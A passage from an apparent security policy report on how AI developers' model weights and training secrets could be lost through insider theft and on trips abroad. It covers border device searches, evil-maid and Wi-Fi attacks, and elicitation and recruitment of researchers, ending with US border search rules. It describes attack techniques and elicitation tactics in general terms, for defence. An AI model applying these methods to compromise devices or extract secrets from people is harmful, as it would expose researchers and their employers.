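How each person took material depended on what they wanted. Documents and code went through ordinary accounts and storage, and none of the alleged thefts required exceptional hacking skill. Two of the four cases involved a camera or a microphone, which network monitoring does not detect. In both Google cases, the company responded to a first warning by obtaining a signed assurance from the employee, who still had the material, if the Iran allegations are true.

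None of these cases is mainly about the weights of a frontier model, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public prosecution anywhere for stealing them. But people with permission to hold model weights have leaked them. In 2023 Meta released its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week it was on public file-sharing networks. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak was a theft from inside a leading laboratory, which is the main concern of RAND's report on weights, and neither is known to have led to a prosecution.

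The absence of a weights case could mean that developers guard weights well, that large transfers are easy to spot, or that thefts have gone undetected. Known cases are a poor guide here, because the public usually hears of a theft only if someone notices it and the employer reports it, despite the embarrassment and the risk of discussing its secrets in court. Prosecutors also need physical or digital evidence, which is easier to find when someone has copied files than when they have shared secrets in conversation, and they usually need a suspect who is still in the country. The detection times in the table are therefore probably too short as estimates for thefts in general, because they exclude thefts that nobody has found.

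Prosecutions also underrepresent some types of insider. Both trade-secret offences require knowledge and intent, so an employee who carelessly says too much at a conference won't be charged with either. Someone who copied files under threat might come forward as a victim or witness, or not at all. The Justice Department gives priority to cases with links to China, Iran and other foreign states, so the nationalities of the people it charges partly reflect where investigators look. Li's case, in which the alleged destination was a nearby American competitor, came to light because his employer sued.

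## How can a laptop or phone be compromised on a trip?

Even an engineer who has no intention of stealing secrets can lose them on a trip abroad, because other people may be able to get hold of the engineer's laptop or phone. They may copy its data, or alter the device so that it keeps sending out data after the owner has it back. Disk encryption is a good defence against copying as long as the device is switched off, but a much weaker one against alteration.

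### What disk encryption protects

Disk encryption scrambles a drive's contents so that only a secret key can make them readable. The computer needs that key in its working memory whenever it opens a file. If a stranger gets hold of a laptop, the safety of its data therefore depends heavily on whether the key is in memory at the time.

| State of the device | Where the key is | What someone holding the device can read |
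|---|---|---|
| Powered off | Not in memory | Almost nothing, if the passphrase is strong and the encryption has no flaw |
| Locked but running, or asleep | In memory | Little through the keyboard, but possibly everything with equipment that reads the memory |
| Unlocked | In memory | Everything the owner can read |

A powered-off laptop is safest if the owner has to type something before the computer can obtain the encryption key. Windows laptops often don't require this. Their encryption system, BitLocker, relies on a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). According to Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*, the chip by default releases the key at startup without any user action if the startup software and settings have not changed. A thief who turns on such a laptop still faces the sign-in screen, but the key is already in memory. Owners can add a startup PIN, which the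 chip requires before it releases the key.

In May 2026 a researcher using the alias Nightmare-Eclipse published an attack called YellowKey. Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reported that it gave anyone holding a Windows 11 laptop with default settings full access to the encrypted drive within seconds. Even fully updated laptops were exposed until Microsoft issued a patch. NCSC Ireland's *Security Feature bypass in Windows OS(Multiple)* (2026), an advisory from the Irish cyber security agency, says that a startup PIN also blocks the attack. As of mid-June, the US government had not added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, has described another BitLocker flaw that lets someone with physical access unlock the drive under certain conditions.

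Sleep mode is a common weak point because a sleeping laptop keeps the disk encryption key in memory and does not ask for the startup PIN when it wakes. Memory chips also retain their contents briefly after losing power, which gives a skilled attacker a short time to read them. Microsoft recommends that people who may face such an attacker set a startup PIN and shut down or hibernate the laptop before it leaves their control. Hibernation saves the contents of memory to the encrypted drive and cuts the power. Without a PIN, hibernating adds little protection because the laptop's security chip releases the key again when someone presses the power button.

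Phones work in a similar way. After a restart, most of a phone's data stays encrypted until the owner first enters the passcode. From then on, many of the encryption keys remain available even when the screen is locked.

### At the airport

Stealing a laptop at an airport requires no technical skill, and travelers probably lose more laptops to ordinary thieves than to intelligence services. If the laptop is encrypted and switched off, the thief gets little more than the hardware. The owner also notices the loss, so the employer can cancel the laptop's logins the same day.

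Strangers have more time with a device in checked luggage, and the owner doesn't know what they did with it. Micah Lee, a digital security specialist, tested this risk over two years by carrying a decoy laptop in his checked bag on three trips to Europe and five within the United States. In *It's Impossible to Prove Your Laptop Hasn't Been Hacked* (The Intercept, 2018), he reports finding eight notices from the US Transportation Security Administration saying that its staff had searched his luggage, but no sign that anyone had altered the laptop. Keeping devices in hand luggage avoids this risk unless someone asks the traveler to hand them over.

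### During a border inspection

An official who persuades or forces a traveller to unlock a phone doesn't need to break its encryption. The legal power to demand this varies by country, but any officer with an unlocked phone and a cable can copy a great deal of data during an ordinary stop.

Some of the best-documented examples come from China. In 2019 border police were installing an app on the phones of people crossing from Kyrgyzstan into the Xinjiang region. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung asked computer scientists to examine the app, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Operation Honey Bee* sets out their findings. The app gave the border officer a report listing the phone's contacts, text messages, recent calls and social media accounts. It also calculated a checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every file on the phone and compared it with a stored list of 73,315. Researchers and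 journalists reconstructed more than 2,000 of the listed files, which included religious propaganda, a document on the Dalai Lama and a Japanese rock song.

CERT-EU's *Chinese surveillance app* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, adds that the procedure took about an hour and that officers installed the app out of the owner's sight. They plugged iPhones into a scanner instead of installing the app. The app became publicly known because officers had failed to remove it from some phones. CERT-EU did not know whether the app stayed active after the inspection.

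A checksum search can only find exact copies of files the searcher already has. It can detect a banned video but not an unpublished training recipe, so this part of the app was evidently not built for industrial espionage. The contacts and messages would be more useful to a spy because they show whom a researcher works with and what they discuss.

A later Chinese tool, Massistant, collects more. Lookout (2025), a company that sells phone security software, found that this Android app gathers location data, text messages, images, audio, contacts and Signal messages from phones that police have confiscated. Signal encrypts messages sent between phones, but that doesn't protect them once someone else has the unlocked phone. Massistant works with a program on a police computer and normally deletes itself when an officer unplugs the cable. Chinese users had posted online about finding it on phones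 that police had returned.

Lookout examined the code and the users' posts, but did not observe police using Massistant on foreign business travellers. For such inspections in general, it cites only "anecdotal reports". The developers wrote the app's own messages only in Chinese and American English, which suggests that they expected some phone owners to be foreign. Lookout also mentions returned phones on which surveillance software kept running, but does not say how many or whose. Its samples of Massistant date from mid-2019 to early 2023, so police may now use something newer.

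US border officers examined 14,876 devices by hand and another 1,297 with forensic equipment in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, according to government figures reported in Android Authority's *The US is searching the phones of more travelers than ever* (2025). Searches over the full year rose by 18.1 percent. Mint's *Thinking of traveling to US* reports that officers searched the devices of fewer than 0.1 percent of international arrivals, while Android Authority puts the share below 0.01 percent. Few travellers are searched by either estimate, but officers who already have an interest in someone do not choose at random. There appears to be no comparable public count for China.

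A traveller who refuses to unlock a device may face a long delay or lose the device for a while, and refusing may not protect the data. *Forensic evidence of Russia hacking activist's device highlights alleged failure by Cellebrite* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, found that Russian authorities had used commercial forensic tools to get into activist Andrey Pivovarov's phone. The most reliable protection at a border is to carry a device that holds very little data.

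### In an empty hotel room

Hotel staff, and anyone who can borrow their keys, may be alone with a guest's laptop for hours. In an "evil maid" attack, the intruder alters the laptop and waits for the owner to type the passphrase, rather than trying to decrypt the drive. In an example from *"Evil Maid" Attacks on Encrypted Hard Drives*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, a maid replaces the program that starts the computer while the guest is out at dinner, then returns the next night to remove the traces.

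The attack is possible because the program that prompts for the passphrase usually has to be stored on a small, unencrypted part of the drive. An intruder can replace it with a version that looks and works the same but installs spyware once the owner has unlocked the drive. An intruder with more time can change the firmware, which is software stored on a chip inside the laptop and runs before anything on the drive. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious firmware. The Italian company Hacking Team sold this type of software to customers including governments.

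Verified startup, called Secure Boot on Windows laptops, is the main defence against altered startup software. It checks that each startup program comes from a trusted source before the computer runs it. On a laptop with BitLocker, a security chip called the TPM also records what has run. If the record is not as expected, the chip does not release the disk key, and the laptop asks for a long recovery password. An unexpected request for this password in a hotel room may be a sign of tampering, although a legitimate firmware change can also cause it.

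These checks do not cover every part of the machine and may miss a small recorder fitted between the keyboard and the main board. They do not help if the intruder takes the laptop and leaves an identical model in the original's scratched and stickered case. The owner then types the passphrase into the substitute, which transmits it to whoever has the original.

Tamper evidence can reveal some attacks that verified startup misses. Seals over the screws may show that someone opened the case, and a spare phone can record movement in the room, though The Intercept warns that the app it describes for this produces many false alarms. Neither method stops an intruder, but both can warn the owner before they type the passphrase.

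Lee covered the decoy laptop in hacker stickers and left it on his hotel desk while he was out, hoping to catch an evil maid. Before and after each trip, he spent a few hours recording checksums of the drive and main firmware. He never found tampering. He thought that most likely nobody had tried, but an attacker might also have recognised the decoy or changed a component he did not check. Eight trips are also too few to show that the risk is low. If the chance of tampering were 30 percent on every trip, eight clean trips would still happen about 6 percent of the time.

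The expense and risk of such attacks are a better reason to think they are rare. An intruder may need to travel, follow the target and break into a room, whereas one person in an office can send deceptive emails to thousands of people. But this argument is weaker for senior researchers at a frontier AI developer than for most travellers, because their access could be worth far more than the operation would cost.

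The known cases involve intelligence services. In 2009 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planted malware on the computer of a Syrian official staying at a London hotel. The malware sent them details of a Syrian nuclear facility, which Israel destroyed in 2007. *Mossad Hacked Syrian Official's Computer* (Schneier, 2009) adds that the computer was unattended in the hotel room. Leaked documents obtained by The Intercept (2014) show that the US National Security Agency had agents in China, Germany and South Korea working on what it called "physical subversion" of devices and networks. The documents do not show how often the agency tampered with travellers' laptops.

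### Chargers, accessories and conference halls

A USB port carries both power and data, so a malicious charging point or cable could in principle copy files or install software. AzerNEWS's *US officials use temporary phones in China over cybersecurity fears*, citing Fox News, reported in May 2026 that security agencies discourage officials from using local charging points. The article gives no example of a device being compromised this way, and confirmed cases are hard to find. A traveller can avoid most of the risk by bringing a charger and plugging it into a wall socket.

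The danger from laptop accessories is better understood, but not necessarily common. Some ports, including Thunderbolt, let an accessory read the computer's memory directly to speed up transfers. Microsoft warns that an attacker could plug in a purpose-built device and search the memory for BitLocker keys. The laptop must be running or asleep, and the attacker needs a short time alone with it. Newer versions of Thunderbolt have protections against this, and a startup PIN reduces the risk if the owner does not use sleep mode.

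At a conference, an unlocked laptop on a table is an easier target than any of these ports. An attacker may not have to touch it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include observable screens among the ways algorithmic insights can leak, and a researcher who edits slides in a crowded hall may show an unpublished result to the people sitting behind them.

### On a hostile network

Whoever controls a Wi-Fi network can watch and interfere with its traffic. Most websites and company services now encrypt their connections, so an eavesdropper can see which servers a laptop contacts but usually not what it sends them. The greater danger is that the attacker can send back malicious data, such as a fake sign-in page or an exploit for a flaw in the laptop's software. A virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to the company, prevents much of this interference, but it does not protect a password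 that the traveller types into a fake page before the VPN connects.

The best-documented case involves the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2018 the US Department of Justice charged seven GRU officers over a hacking campaign whose targets included anti-doping agencies. Prosecutors say the officers first attacked from Russia, often with deceptive emails. If that didn't get them a login with the access they wanted, a team flew to where the targets were and broke into the Wi-Fi networks the targets used, including hotel networks.

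The indictment, which the National Security Archive has published, alleges that one of the officers was in Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics and in Lausanne that September, and that in both cities he compromised networks used by staff with access to the anti-doping agencies' systems. Dark Reading's *US Indicts 7 Russian Intel Officers for Hacking Anti-Doping Organizations* reports that in Rio the team targeted a US anti-doping official's computer through Wi-Fi at the official's hotel and elsewhere.

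No court has tested these allegations, but Dutch intelligence independently supported them after disrupting another of the team's operations in 2018. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GRU Officers Allegedly Hacked Wi-Fi Networks Worldwide*, Dutch officers confirmed that the team's equipment had also been used at the Swiss hotel and at one in Kuala Lumpur. The GRU apparently sent people abroad only when easier methods had failed. If other services work the same way, a company's strong defenses against remote attacks may give them more reason to target its staff on trips.

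### When the device comes home

The clearest public example of a phone returned with spyware on it involves a man who was not travelling. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* (2024) describes the case of Kirill Parubets, a Russian programmer whom the authorities accused of sending money to Ukraine. They searched his apartment, took his phone and beat him to make him reveal the password. They held him for 15 days, while Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) tried to recruit him as an informant. After the FSB returned the phone, he noticed a strange notification. Citizen Lab found a fake version of a call-recording app on the phone that could track his location, record calls and keystrokes, and read encrypted messages.

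Attackers can also install spyware on a phone remotely, wherever its owner is, but this is technically harder than installing it by hand with the passcode. A border stop or detention abroad can give the authorities both the phone and the passcode, as the arrest in Moscow did. Parubets was lucky to see a notification. Citizen Lab cautions that other implants may show no visible sign, and it advises anyone who gets a phone back from a security service not to trust it without detailed expert analysis.

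Even experts who can prove that a device was tampered with cannot prove that one wasn't. They can check only the places they think of, and malicious firmware could in theory return false data to the software that inspects it. Massistant is normally gone from the phone before the owner gets it back. Copying a drive may not change anything on it, so Lee's before-and-after checksums would not have revealed an intruder who only made a copy. The intruder could keep the encrypted copy and read it later, after obtaining the passphrase some other way.

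Erasing a device removes spyware from its ordinary storage but may leave altered firmware in place. For this reason, some organisations destroy devices after sensitive trips. Shortly before the US president's aircraft left Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, an aide collected the temporary phones that White House staff had used in China, to wipe or dispose of them. Reporters also had to hand over phones they had used in China and go without them until the aircraft landed, according to The Straits Times' *Reporters face rare phone restrictions on Air Force One*. These precautions show that the White House took the risk seriously, but not that anyone had compromised a phone.

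### From the laptop to the company's servers

An attacker may want a researcher's laptop mainly as a way into the employer's network. The laptop stores login tokens, which a server issues only after the employee has passed every check, often including a code from a phone. Someone who copies a token can often use it on another computer and skip those checks. Laptops may also hold password databases and the keys to remote servers.

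Malware on the laptop can wait until the traveller is home and signed in, then act through that session, so it does not need to copy anything from the laptop. The server will log this activity as the employee's, from their usual machine.

An attacker who compromises a travel laptop can take the files on it and, while the owner's login still works, open anything else the company lets that account access. At an AI developer, an ordinary engineer's account may not have permission to download the weights, and such a large transfer would be conspicuous, but stolen research notes and code could blend in with normal traffic. A compromised laptop is therefore probably a greater threat to training secrets than to weights.

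In December 2007, a US government laptop may have been copied when it was left unattended during Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's visit to Beijing. CBS News' *Chinese May Have Hacked U.S. Laptop* reported that US authorities were investigating whether Chinese officials had secretly copied the laptop and used the information to try to hack into the Commerce Department. Three serious break-in attempts followed soon after the trip, according to ABC News' *China denies hacking U.S. government computer*. The timing is suggestive, but the reports do not confirm that anyone copied the laptop, and China denied any knowledge of it.

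In the GRU case, prosecutors allege that officers in Lausanne used a hotel's Wi-Fi to compromise the laptop and login details of a senior official at a Canadian anti-doping agency, and that their colleagues then used those details to enter the agency's network in Canada. No public case appears to show an attacker reaching an AI developer this way.

Companies can make stolen logins less useful by having tokens expire quickly, or by tying them to a chip in the laptop so that a copy fails on any other machine. Tying tokens to a chip does not stop malware that runs on the laptop itself. Restricting what an account can open from abroad limits the damage during the trip, but not after the traveller brings an infected laptop home. The company can also cancel the logins, but only if somebody suspects a problem, so a stolen laptop may do less harm than one that an officer takes out of sight for an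 hour and returns apparently untouched.

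## How are researchers approached or pressured abroad?

A researcher who travels without a laptop can still disclose a training recipe, because the people they meet can ask about it, offer money for it or threaten them. RAND's experts ranked such approaches as the most pressing threat to algorithmic insights, but the publicly documented cases come mostly from aviation, social media and government rather than AI laboratories.

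### How elicitation works

Elicitation means drawing out protected information through conversation that seems ordinary. The elicitor decides in advance what to find out, and the target doesn't realise that anyone is collecting it. According to *Elicitation* (2021), a guide for defence contractors' staff from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), an elicitor tries to meet the target away from work, where people relax and may be drinking, and is willing to spread the questions over a long period.

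The conversation often starts with a broad subject and narrows to the one that interests the elicitor. According to the FBI (2015), a good elicitor then returns to general topics, presumably so that the target remembers those instead of the sensitive one. Elicitors also give a high and a low guess so that the target will supply the real number, say something false so that the target will correct it, or share something "off the record" so that the target will feel obliged to do the same. These methods work because people like to be helpful and to seem well informed, and because they underestimate how valuable a detail is to someone else.

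Some approaches take the form of professional requests. DCSA warns that an invitation to review a paper close to a researcher's own work may be an attempt to get them to correct it using unpublished results. Such attempts are hard to spot because most review invitations are genuine.

Research conferences are a good place for spies to elicit information. Researchers presenting posters are there to answer strangers' technical questions, so a spy needs little more than a conference badge to question them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that dinners and receptions lower people's guard. Advice on dodging questions does not help researchers who do not know that a detail is secret.

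### An invented dinner conversation

Suppose a researcher meets a friendly engineer at a conference dinner. The researcher's company has released a model that is unusually good at mathematics, and the engineer wants to know how the company trained it.

The engineer begins with the price of chips and moves on to the shortage of good training text. The engineer guesses that most laboratories now use other models to write between 10 and 60 percent of their data, and the researcher says the upper end is closer. The engineer then remarks that adding mathematics late in a training run never works. The researcher, who spent months making it work, replies that it works if you first lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). When the engineer complains about a filter that threw away good data, the researcher sympathises and mentions that a small model now grades every document.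 The engineer doubts that reinforcement learning was worth the expense. The researcher says it was, but only on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the two go back to talking about chips.

People routinely give answers like these at conferences. Together, the answers outline a recipe that covers how much data to generate, when to add mathematics, how to filter and what to practise on. A rival considering five options for each of these four choices would face $5^4 = 625$ combinations. Answers that leave two options for each choice reduce that to $2^4 = 16$. The actual saving would be smaller, because no laboratory would test every combination. The engineer also still lacks the code and the exact settings, but can put the remaining questions to one of the researcher's colleagues the next day.

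### Invitations, job offers and money

The clearest case of recruitment through travel comes from aviation. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, began targeting experts at companies including GE Aviation in 2013. He invited them to China to present at a university and paid their travel costs and a stipend, according to Flying's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*. Fox Business' *Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for espionage targeting GE Aviation* reports that he used aliases and front companies, and that Chinese officials called the charges a "pure fabrication".

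Authorities arrested Xu in Belgium in April 2018 as he tried to meet a GE employee. Prosecutors did not charge the employee. According to the US Department of Justice, an American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence. A paid talk gives the host a reason to ask technical questions and brings the expert to a place the host controls. The same approach could easily work in AI, where invited talks are a normal part of a career.

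Recruiters may make first contact online. In 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that Chinese military intelligence was using job and networking sites to find people with access to secrets. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) describes how a fake consultancy first asks for an article on a harmless topic, then gradually moves to sensitive questions. The target has often revealed too much by the time they become suspicious. The warning mainly concerned government and military staff, though ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* reports that it also mentioned academics.

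Hackers have used fake offers of collaboration to target people who work on AI policy. The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts* reported in October 2026 that a group had posed as experts including Lynne Parker, a former White House official. The emails proposed joint AI projects, then led recipients to a site that stole passwords. The security company Proofpoint attributed the campaign to China and counted fewer than ten targets. It thought the hackers were interested in American policymaking as well as technology.

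Saudi Arabia paid Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users who criticised the kingdom, prosecutors said at his trial. He received a 42-month sentence, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The Alfozan case at OpenAI may involve similar incentives, but it has not come to trial. There appears to be no public case of a foreign state recruiting an AI laboratory employee through ideology alone.

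### Seduction, blackmail and threats to relatives

OpenAI warns its staff about agents who offer sex or romance. Mint reports that OpenAI's training includes a story about spies in Russia who sent a blond woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room, then a red-haired woman, then a young man. In another training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. Mint does not report that either situation happened to anyone at OpenAI.

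Evidence from the wider technology industry is anecdotal. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* summarises an article in The Times that quotes consultants and former officials. One of them described a Russian operative who married an American aerospace employee. The TechSpot article names no AI laboratory, and some of the people quoted work for firms that advise on such risks.

Seduction and elicitation can also produce material for blackmail. Both the FBI and DCSA warn that elicitors collect personal details for later use. Learning about a researcher's debt or affair may be more useful to an elicitor than an answer about training data. Abroad, a blackmailer with official connections can also threaten arrest under local law.

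Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe threats against family members as an extreme form of extortion. A government can pressure an employee whose parents live under its rule even if the employee never travels, though a visit home makes private contact easier. No public case appears to involve threats to the relatives of someone at a frontier AI developer. But victims have strong reasons to stay silent, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that such threats are rare.

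### Detention and bans on leaving

A state can also detain a traveller to gain leverage over an employer or another government. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, days after Canada arrested an executive of the technology company Huawei in December 2018. It released them in September 2021, when the executive went free. States can use detention to recruit people, too. While the FSB held the Russian programmer Kirill Parubets, it pressed him to become an informant.

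In the known AI example, China barred two co-founders of the start-up Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 give such bans a wider legal basis. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the authorities may stop Chinese citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving if they decide that the breach endangered industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security face a ban of six months to three years after they return.

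These exit bans apply to Chinese citizens, including those who work for AI developers abroad and go home to see family. An official could imply to such a visitor that cooperation might help them leave, without mentioning a training recipe. This use of the rules is possible but has not been reported.

Chinese officials, too, reportedly feared that American authorities could detain Chinese AI experts as leverage in negotiations, according to GZERO's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. China now requires some of its researchers to get approval before going abroad.

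### Reading a screen over someone's shoulder

A spy may not have to speak to the researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers captured sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, at 46 companies in eight countries. The Ponemon Institute, a US research organisation, conducted it for 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens. 3M's *Experiments conducted in eight countries reveal high risk of low-tech hacking methods* (2016) reports 157 trials, including an American round that ended in July 2014, so some of the data are more than twelve years old.

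3M's *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem* (2016) describes trials in which a tester posed as a temporary office worker and wore a valid badge. In full view of staff, the tester walked around to see what was visible, put documents marked confidential into a briefcase and photographed a screen. In 68 percent of trials, nobody stopped the tester.

The 91 percent figure probably exaggerates how often the tester got something valuable. Ponemon Institute's *3M Visual Hacking Experiment* (2015), which covers the American round, counted a trial as successful if it produced a single item, even a staff directory or ordinary correspondence. Across all 157 trials, the tester collected 613 items, and 27 percent of them, or about one per trial, were sensitive material such as logins and confidential documents.

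The experiment took place in offices, so it did not test travel. In the American round, a manager at each site had secretly agreed to help. The companies had volunteered, and only one of the 43 American trials was in a research and development department. A stranger in an airport lounge can't get to a traveller's desk, though there are also no colleagues nearby to notice the stranger. The results do suggest that people rarely challenge someone who appears to belong, and this may also apply to anyone with a conference badge.

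Ponemon Institute's *Public Spaces Survey Study* (2017), also sponsored by 3M, was smaller but closer to the conditions of travel. An interviewer approached more than 200 people in American cafés and hotel lobbies, and 46 agreed to talk. Of these, 87 percent said someone had looked over their shoulder at their laptop in a public place, and 76 percent said they had inadvertently looked at someone else's. The survey did not measure what the onlookers learned.

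### Preparing researchers before a trip

Device controls do nothing to stop a traveller from revealing secrets from memory in conversation. A privacy filter makes a screen harder to read from the side, and a clean travel device limits what an official can force the traveller to hand over, but the official can still ask questions.

Companies therefore have to prepare employees who travel. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport, and Mint reports that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about spies. Before a conference, a team can also agree which topics its members may discuss and whom to ask when unsure. A rule that allowed discussion of published work but not of data mixtures, filtering methods or training settings would have covered all four answers in the invented dinner. With such a rule, researchers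 don't have to judge the value of each detail during the conversation.

Researchers also need polite ways to deflect probing questions. The FBI suggests pointing to public sources, asking "Why do you ask?" or saying that the security office would have to approve the discussion. In earlier advice, the FBI (2011) recommended preparing talking points and not engaging in conversation alone. A companion can notice when a stranger keeps returning to one subject, and makes it harder to stage a seduction or a compromising favour. If the police detain one traveller, the other can at least alert the company. Sending two people costs more, though, and two researchers at a large conference will often want to attend different sessions.

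Early reporting lets security staff connect approaches that look innocent on their own, such as the same engineer having separate dinners with three colleagues. It can also weaken a blackmailer's hold over someone who has made a first small mistake. A company can't see approaches to its competitors' staff unless the companies share reports. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked sharing threat information and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security.

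The evidence that such training works is thin. The FBI and DCSA guides cite no tests of their advice. In the American visual-hacking trials, mandatory awareness training was in place in 15 of the 20 trials (75 percent) where the tester saw three or fewer types of information, and in 15 of the 23 (65 percent) where the tester saw more. If two more of those 23 had included training, the difference would have almost disappeared. The training was also not randomly assigned, and keeping a screen out of sight is a different skill from handling a friendly question.

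Alex Engler, one of the people emailed by someone impersonating Lynne Parker, thought the message felt slightly off and discovered the deception by checking with others in the field. His experience suggests that asking colleagues early helps, but he did not attribute his caution to training. A company could better test whether briefings work by sending actors to question its staff at a conference, much as many employers send fake phishing emails, and comparing how much briefed and unbriefed researchers reveal.

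## When can border officials demand access to a device?

Researchers who travel may face compelled access, which is a legal or practical demand by an authority that someone unlock a device or hand over its contents. At American airports, officers may generally search a phone or laptop without a warrant or any suspicion of its owner. The owner can refuse to unlock it, but officers can then keep the device, and they can deny entry to a visa holder.

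### The border exception to the warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police who want to search someone's phone normally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. Border searches are an old exception, which courts justify by the state's right to control who and what crosses its border. Courts treat international airports as part of the border. Officers can also search devices at foreign airports where passengers clear US controls before take-off, according to Mondaq's *International Travel And Work Devices*.

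The exception covers people leaving the country as well as those arriving. Officers may therefore search an employee who is flying out with a copied code base, which can help the employer, although the same power exposes honest researchers' work to officials. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that carries out most of these searches, issued new rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026) lists export-control violations and the "transnational theft of proprietary information" among the crimes that searches can reveal. The reference to theft is new since the 2018 version, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*.

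### Basic and advanced searches

CBP officers need no suspicion to do a basic search, in which they go through the device by hand. In an advanced search, often called a forensic search, they connect equipment to copy or analyse the contents. CBP allows this only when there is reasonable suspicion that someone has broken a law it enforces, or when there is a national security concern. In either case, a senior manager must approve the search. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts about the person or device, but it is a lower standard than probable cause.

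Under the directive, a search still counts as basic if officers connect equipment only to get past a password, defeat encryption or read an external drive. Even without suspicion, officers may therefore try to break into a locked laptop and then search its contents by hand.

Border officials can also keep a record of what they see. Mondaq's *Can They Search My Phone At The Airport?* describes a 2019 search at John F. Kennedy airport in New York in which an officer scrolled through a man's photo gallery and used his own phone to photograph the images. A photograph of a page of training settings would reveal as much as a copy of the file.

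The directive does not define "national security concern." An officer could plausibly decide that an AI researcher's ties to a rival state raise one, although no such case appears to be public. A more senior official, such as a regional director, must approve any search based on this ground alone.

### What officers may read

CBP limits its officers to searching information held on the device itself. They may not intentionally use the device or a traveller's passcode to reach material stored only on a remote server. Before searching, they ask the traveller to disconnect the device from all networks or disconnect it themselves.

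This limit protects model weights and code that stay on a company's servers, but Mondaq warns employers that officers may still see files downloaded or cached on a laptop. A researcher may carry a synchronised folder, months of offline email and the saved history of a work chat without thinking of them as files taken on the trip.

CBP officers may read business information they find, but they must treat it as confidential and protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Communications between lawyers and clients get stronger protection. An officer must contact the agency's lawyers before searching them, and a separate team usually sorts the protected material from the rest. Trade secrets do not get this separate review, even if an engineer tells the officer that a laptop contains them. CBP may share information it retains with other American agencies and with foreign police, but it sends legally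 protected material only to bodies that can safeguard it.

A trade secret should not lose its legal status just because an officer reads it, since competitors still do not know the information. But it is hard for the employer to find out what the officer read. Wilmer Chavarria, who runs a school district in Vermont, sued after officers in Houston searched devices that held data about pupils. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, he alleges that the officers promised not to open that data but took the devices out of his sight, so he cannot tell what they viewed or copied. The directive says owners should normally be present during a search, but it allows officers to stop them from watching it.

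These limits are agency policy, and CBP states that the directive gives travellers no rights. A traveller who sues because an officer mishandled their data therefore has to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

### How long CBP can keep a device

An officer who wants to continue a search after the traveller leaves can detain the device and must issue a receipt, Form 6051D. Detention should ordinarily last no more than five days, but a port director or an official of similar rank can extend it. Beyond 15 days, a more senior official must approve each extension, which can last up to seven days. The directive sets no limit on the number of extensions.

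CBP has a separate deadline for copies, which it must delete within 21 days of the end of the search unless it has a ground for keeping them, such as probable cause. It may also keep information that relates to immigration, customs or other enforcement matters. If CBP holds a laptop for 22 days and finds nothing to retain, it should delete the last copies by day 43.

CBP can also pass the device or a copy to Homeland Security Investigations, a separate agency that then applies its own policy. Other federal agencies that help with a search may keep data if they have independent legal authority to do so. George Anibowei, a Texas immigration lawyer and naturalised citizen, says officers copied his phone at Dallas airport in October 2016 and that the government still has the data. He makes this claim in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anibowei, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear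 his case. Officers took that copy under an older policy, but an employer should not assume that every copy is deleted after three weeks.

### How many travellers officers search

CBP searched 55,318 devices in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, according to figures collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. About a quarter belonged to US citizens. UA.News' *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%*, which relays a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, gives a slightly higher total of 55,424 and puts arrivals at 419 million. Either total works out at

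$$\frac{55{,}318}{419{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.013\%,$$

or one device for every 7,600 travellers. CBP's own figure of less than 0.01 percent of travellers is compatible with this if each person searched carried at least 1.3 devices on average.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers searched 52,080 devices from October 2025 to June 2026, up from 39,251 in the same months a year earlier. About 9 percent of these were advanced searches. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high* reports that CBP is on course for a record year.

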